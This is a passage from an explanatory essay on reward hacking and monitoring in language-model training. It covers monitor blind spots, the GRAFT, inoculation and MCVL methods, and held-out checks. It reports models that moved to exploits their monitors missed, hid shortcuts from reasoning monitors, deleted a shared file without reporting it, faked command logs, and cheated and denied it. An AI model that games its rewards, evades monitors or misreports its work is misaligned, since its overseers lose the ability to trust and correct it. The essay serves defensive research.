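| Hinting at nationality in a loan summary | No extra approval, since the hint has no visible purpose | High approval, since the later decision earns more reward |

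Hindsight feedback is good at correcting mistaken expectations but weak at denying credit to exploits that bring later gains, and approval in advance is the reverse. Liang and colleagues prove that the further raters see into the future, the closer their choices come to those of a rater who knows the full long-term outcome. This helps if the outcome is a good measure of what designers want. If the agent can manipulate the outcome, or the outcome rewards the wrong thing, a longer view brings back the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning.

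In the shop, the outcome depended on a fixed list of product features that the chatbot could not edit, and each conversation led to a single purchase. In the loan task, the rewarded answers were themselves biased, so a more accurate view of the outcome made the approval worse. Before using hindsight feedback, designers need to check that the outcome measures the right thing and that the agent cannot alter the record of it. This is easier to check for a chatbot that gives advice than for an agent that can change the systems it works in.

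## Telling whether an exploit is gone or only undetected

When a monitor stops flagging answers during training, the policy may have stopped exploiting, or it may have moved to exploits that the monitor misses. The flags alone can't distinguish these outcomes, because in both cases the policy earns a high reward and the monitor flags almost nothing.

### When a penalty moves a policy into a blind spot

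The break-even calculation used a single detection rate for all exploits, but an overseer may catch some kinds more often than others. If exploit j earns aⱼ before any penalty and the overseer flags it with probability dⱼ, its average reward is

aⱼ − dⱼP.

For an exploit that the overseer never flags, dⱼ is zero, so raising P only makes other exploits less attractive.

A penalty pushes a policy into such a blind spot under four conditions:

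- The overseer's errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.
- The missed exploit still earns more than honest work.
- The policy sometimes tries the missed exploit during training.
- The overseer's verdict is part of the reward, or decides which answers training reinforces.

Some penalties fail differently. Wong and colleagues found that when penalties were too weak, the policy kept using the exploit that the monitor could detect.

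Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, answers questions about household objects and earns 1.0 for a correct answer. On questions about colour, the reward also includes a mistaken bonus of 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to 0.3. The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed", and a flagged answer receives a penalty of 10.

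| Answer | Reward without oversight | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without oversight, the model learned to use both "indeed" and "actually" often. With the penalty, it settled on "indeed".

A bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect on training, even though a correct answer earns 1.0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The groups here had 32 answers. If all 32 are correct and only one contains "indeed", that answer gets an advantage of about 5.5, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. The exploit was also easy to find, since about 6% of the model's answers already used the undetectable form before training.

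### A penalty that left a quarter of answers exploiting

In their main experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the puzzle environment where the model returns both a solution file and a test file. They count three main exploits: replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number must be used exactly once, and swapping the puzzle for an easier one. The monitor flags every replaced test and nothing else. Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the test in about 2.0% of answers, deleted the rule in 1.6% and swapped the puzzle in 0.8%.

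Without oversight, the model learned to replace the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, no answers replaced the test, but about 26% deleted the rule instead. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula predicts for an exploit that is never detected. The share probably stayed well below 100% because an honest solution earns the same reward, so deleting the rule increases the reward only on puzzles that the model would otherwise fail.

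Ward and colleagues also worked out which model a developer would pick if they could rely only on the monitor. They scored each model by its proxy reward minus twice its rate of detectable exploits. Among the models trained with methods other than their own, the highest-scoring one was trained with the penalty and exploited in 28% of its answers.

This experiment shows what a complete blind spot does, but not how common such blind spots are. Ward and colleagues designed the monitor to miss two of the exploits and chose environments where penalties would fail in this way. The language-model judges in Wong and colleagues' runs had partial blind spots, which a large enough penalty could in principle overcome.

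### Confining what the model learns from exploits

The response that Ward and colleagues propose, GRAFT, lets the model learn the exploit but keeps much of that learning in parameters that designers can delete. It works in four steps:

1. Designers add two small sets of new neurons, called adapters, to every layer of the network, and freeze everything else. One adapter is called RETAIN and the other FORGET.
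2. The model answers prompts with both adapters switched on. The monitor has no effect on the rewards.
3. An unflagged answer updates both adapters. A flagged answer updates only FORGET, with twice the usual strength.
4. After training, designers delete FORGET.

A flagged exploit earns the same reward as a missed one, so training does not favor the missed one. The double strength in the third step serves the same purpose. Blocking updates to RETAIN roughly halves what the model learns from a flagged answer, so without the doubling, detected exploits would spread more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would again act as a kind of reward.

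The group's mean also needs a correction. Suppose that in a group of 16, eight flagged exploits and two honest solutions earn 1, and six failed attempts earn 0. The mean is 0.625. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages of the eight unflagged answers add up to 2 × 0.375 − 6 × 0.625 = −3, so RETAIN would learn mainly from negative advantages. GRAFT computes the mean from the unflagged answers alone, which gives 0.25, and their advantages then add up to zero.

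The final model runs without FORGET, so a small part of training also runs without it. In the main experiment, 64 of every 1,088 answers came from exploit-free versions of LeetCode problems, and these answers updated only RETAIN.

Before deletion, the trained model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers. After deletion, it used exploits of any kind in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before training. Its score on the task itself was 79%, up from 60%. When Ward and colleagues repeated the procedure but let every answer update both adapters, exploits remained in about 22% of answers after they deleted FORGET. Deleting parameters is therefore enough only if the monitor has first controlled which answers update them.

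The undetectable exploits never spread in these runs, even before deletion. Once many answers in a group pass by replacing the test, an answer that passes by deleting the rule no longer stands out, so training reinforces it much less.

Ward and colleagues then gave the trained models a new coding task with editable tests. The table gives totals across the kinds of exploit they counted.

| Training in Countdown-Code | Exploits in the new task | Score on hidden tests |
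|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| No oversight | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Penalty | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 9.9% | 31.3% |

The model trained with the penalty exploited more than three times as often as the starting model. Most of its exploits hard-coded the expected results of the visible tests, which is impossible in Countdown-Code, so the penalty had not prevented a broader habit of exploiting. GRAFT's advantage is partly unfair, because the new task uses LeetCode problems and GRAFT had trained on exploit-free LeetCode problems. Training on those problems alone gave an exploit rate of 8.8% and a score of 46.4%.

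### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT works only if what FORGET learns from detected exploits also applies to undetected ones. In one of six small test environments, a model had to add numbers, but the reward mistakenly included a bonus for certain words. When Ward and colleagues swapped which words the monitor could detect, the model still exploited the bonus in about 60% of cases after they deleted FORGET.

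A second failure comes from leaving the reward unchanged. In a sorting task where the mistaken reward favoured copying the list unsorted, the model came to copy on every prompt, so it produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better on the intended task because it made sorting worthwhile on at least some prompts. Honest answers also update both adapters, so deleting FORGET can remove some useful skill. GRAFT often scored lower than a penalty on the intended task for one or both of these reasons.

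The RETAIN-only part of training made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but without it, performance fell almost to zero in two of the small environments and below the starting model's in another. Designers may struggle to find exploit-free problems for RETAIN. In the small environments, Ward and colleagues instead used the original task with a penalty on flagged answers, so RETAIN had some exposure to the monitor.

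The monitor doesn't need to catch every example of a detectable exploit. When it flagged only half, a quarter or a tenth of them at random, GRAFT still left fewer exploits than a penalty with the same monitor. Partial labels were also enough in a test with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which learned by imitating recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained exploits, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt then told the model to get around the intended solution, it exploited in none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model that had imitated only honest recordings. Without such a prompt, most methods had exploit rates below 5% and the comparison was unclear. Each method was trained only once. The test also did not include a blind spot, because the labelled exploits were chosen at random.

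None of the reinforcement learning experiments used a language model as the monitor. Ward and colleagues suggest that designers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for GRAFT, depending on how much harm a policy that evades the monitor could do.

### Permission to exploit during training

Inoculation prompting also does not change the reward. During training, designers use the prompt to tell the model to exploit, or that exploiting is acceptable, and they remove this text afterwards. They hope the model learns to exploit only when the prompt permits it.

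When researchers at Anthropic trained a model that learned to exploit the company's production coding environments, misaligned behaviour rose on all six of their evaluations, starting at about the time exploits passed 2% of episodes. In one inoculation prompt, they told the model that exploiting helps the developers find weak points in their environments and therefore counts as good behaviour.

In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, the best of several inoculation prompts reduced exploits but did not eliminate them, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. It also used exploits in about 25% of its answers on the new coding task. When only half of the training prompts allowed exploits, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. The model could then keep learning the real task from the other half.

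Inoculation prompting gives the policy no monitor verdict to evade. However, designers must write a prompt that covers the exploit, and a prompt that mentions only replaced tests may not cover a deleted rule. Ward and colleagues used their monitor before training to find candidate exploits.

### Rejecting suspect updates

Designers can also judge an update by the policy it would produce. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) develops such a method, MCVL, for agents that learn from stored experiences.

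The agent starts with a set of experiences that contain no exploits. From these it learns to predict rewards and to estimate how good a situation is. When the reward from a new experience differs noticeably from the prediction, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimates, which stay fixed during the comparison, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

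In one test, an agent earns reward for moving a box upwards. A faulty cell gives 5 points, but using it repeatedly moves the box down. The copy that learns from the 5 points heads for the faulty cell. This copy scores lower under the current estimates, which don't include the bonus, so MCVL discards the experience. In a variant where collecting the 5 points doesn't interfere with the box, MCVL keeps every experience.

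The method comes with a guarantee if the estimates are accurate to within ε of each copy's true expected reward. Write J for true reward, Ĵ for estimated reward, and π₊ and π₀ for the copies with and without the experience. If MCVL accepts, then

J(π₊) ≥ Ĵ(π₊) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π₀) − ε ≥ J(π₀) − 2ε.

An accepted experience therefore causes a loss of at most 2ε. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still add up over a long run.

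In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned the exploits. The result depended on the estimates in one grid world, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. MCVL prevented the exploit there only when it scored the copies with a model of the world that the bucket did not affect.

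Getting clean starting data may be the main obstacle to using this method in other settings. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it by removing the exploit from the environment. For the robots, they used random movement, which rarely triggers the exploits; one exploit requires a robot arm to stay in a small region for 15 frames in a row. Sampling from a language model that already exploits in 4.7% of its answers would not produce clean data, and training two copies of a large model for each surprising reward would take a lot of compute.

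### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of an exploit. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the reasoning of a much more capable model. Running the monitor during training exposed exploits and bugs that the researchers could then fix in the environment.

Fixing the environment leaves the reasoning informative, but penalising the reasoning may not. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have greatly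 overestimated the improvement. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The accident is good evidence that such a penalty can change what the reasoning reveals without changing behaviour as much. It isn't evidence that the model planned to hide anything, since training makes unpenalised text more common, including reasoning that omits the shortcut. It also doesn't establish what happens when designers penalise only actions. In the earlier loan experiment, the model signalled nationality through tone even when an error had reversed the penalty for mentioning it, so concealment can arise without a penalty.

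### Whether more training makes exploits harder to find

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that these cases follow from training on rewards in general. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations earn more on average than compliance, even after penalties, training favours treating safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what the designers want. Baum argues that such training can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward never evaluates the reasoning.

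Separate alignment training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in only one of them. Further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum concludes that better monitors help but lead to a contest in which even one loss may be unacceptable, and that a safe method should become safer with more training.

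The overseer's task is harder because the policy gets feedback more easily than the monitor does. Training can use the monitor to score as many of the policy's answers as the budget allows. The monitor improves only when somebody supplies correct labels, and for unfamiliar exploits those labels ultimately have to come from people. Adding a monitor therefore gives the policy a new reward to optimise, and the policy can still exploit the mistakes in that reward.

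Both arguments describe the direction in which training pushes a policy, not how far a particular run will go. Many failures are also simpler than a contest between a policy and a monitor. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents expected a check on whether they had used the intended vulnerability, but Gans and Holden report that OpenAI's grader did not check this.

Recent test results seem more encouraging than the theory. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from the same tests, published in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

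| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tests cover more than grader tampering. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

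A few months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The two sets of tests used different tasks, so comparing their results does not measure progress. The large differences within Gray Swan's results show that high rates of cheating are not inevitable in current models, but they don't show which training methods caused the differences or whether penalties played any part.

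OpenAI reported a similar improvement in September 2026. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The count would also halve if misbehaviour stayed the same and the monitor caught half as much of it, so the drop alone doesn't show that misbehaviour fell.

If an agent reports a faulty test, an overseer can find the problem even when the agent has exploited it. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions that faced a test contradicting their instructions. They cheated in 64.4% of cases, a rate that was high partly because the conflict was deliberate. Later versions were more likely to tell the user about the faulty test, and Claude Opus 5 did so in every report. By a rough estimate, half of the agents that cheated also mentioned it.

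In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The task was an obvious trap and the work took only a couple of days, so peralice calls the results very tentative. If the effect is real, a test that the model recognises could greatly underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere.

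### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model may behave well because it has learned the intended task or because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out, both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the designers intend. The behaviour differs only if the model believes that the grader rewards something else.

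Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created such beliefs on purpose. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

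grader gap = share using the style when the grader prefers it − share using it when the grader opposes it.

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. It matters that the grader's preference conflicts with another authority's, because a model that had only read that graders like a style might assume that users like it too.

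Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a capabilities-only training run of OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than it had earlier in training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or task completion.

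The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The average gap was 86 points for a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to exploit its rewards, compared with 33 for the original. The test also identified which authority each of three models deliberately made sycophantic favoured in short programming tasks.

The evidence that the gap grows comes from one training run of one model, so it is too early to conclude that reinforcement learning generally makes models defer more to graders. The measurement is still useful for a model that does well on every honesty test, because it can show whether the good results depend on what the model expects the grader to reward.

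A large gap also isn't proof of exploits, because a model that follows its grader closely may never exploit anything as long as the grader rewards honest work. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader at all.

### Checks that can find a hidden exploit

The most direct check is to take a random sample of answers that earned a high reward and drew no flag, and examine them with a reliable method that training never used. This can be a hidden test suite or an expert reading the code. If the check always recognises an exploit, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is modest unless exploits are rare:

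| Share of unflagged answers that are exploits | Answers to check |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ten careful checks would probably have revealed the deleted rule in Ward and colleagues' penalised models. If the checks recognised only a tenth of the exploits, it would take 114 of them. For agents that act on a computer, the checks should use records that the agent can't write to. Gans and Holden cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that found some agents had developed ways to make a log of their commands show actions they had not taken.

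An exploit-free copy of the task gives a second estimate. If a policy passes 95% of problems when it can edit the tests and 70% of similar problems when it can't, exploits probably account for most of the 25-point difference. The copy should look as much like the original as possible, since a policy may behave differently if it can tell from the prompt that the tests are read-only. The comparison misses exploits that a policy adds as a backup to correct code, because those answers would pass either way.

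A monitor not used in training can examine far more answers than people can. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking in programming tasks, and that hidden tests added very little. But they tested finished models, not policies trained against that judge. Training against one judge can also weaken others, as it did in Wong and colleagues' runs, so the monitor kept out of training should work differently from the one used in it, for example by running code instead of reading it.

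These checks lose value if designers use them repeatedly to choose between training runs. Picking the run in which a held-out monitor flags the fewest problems favours runs with exploits the monitor misses, even though no policy was trained against it. Designers can keep one check for choosing between runs and another for a final test.

Testing the model on tasks with different opportunities to exploit also helps. The penalised Countdown-Code model never replaced a test in its own environment, but its hard-coded answers were easy to find in the new one. Designers can also run the same task with and without a sentence that identifies it as a test, and treat a large difference as a reason to doubt all their other results.

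Reviewers should also compare a model's reports with its actions. When peralice first read Fable 5.2's supposed cheating, the explanations were convincing enough to suggest that the automated grader had made a mistake. A closer look at the code showed a small but important difference between the numbers in the solutions and those in the model's reports.
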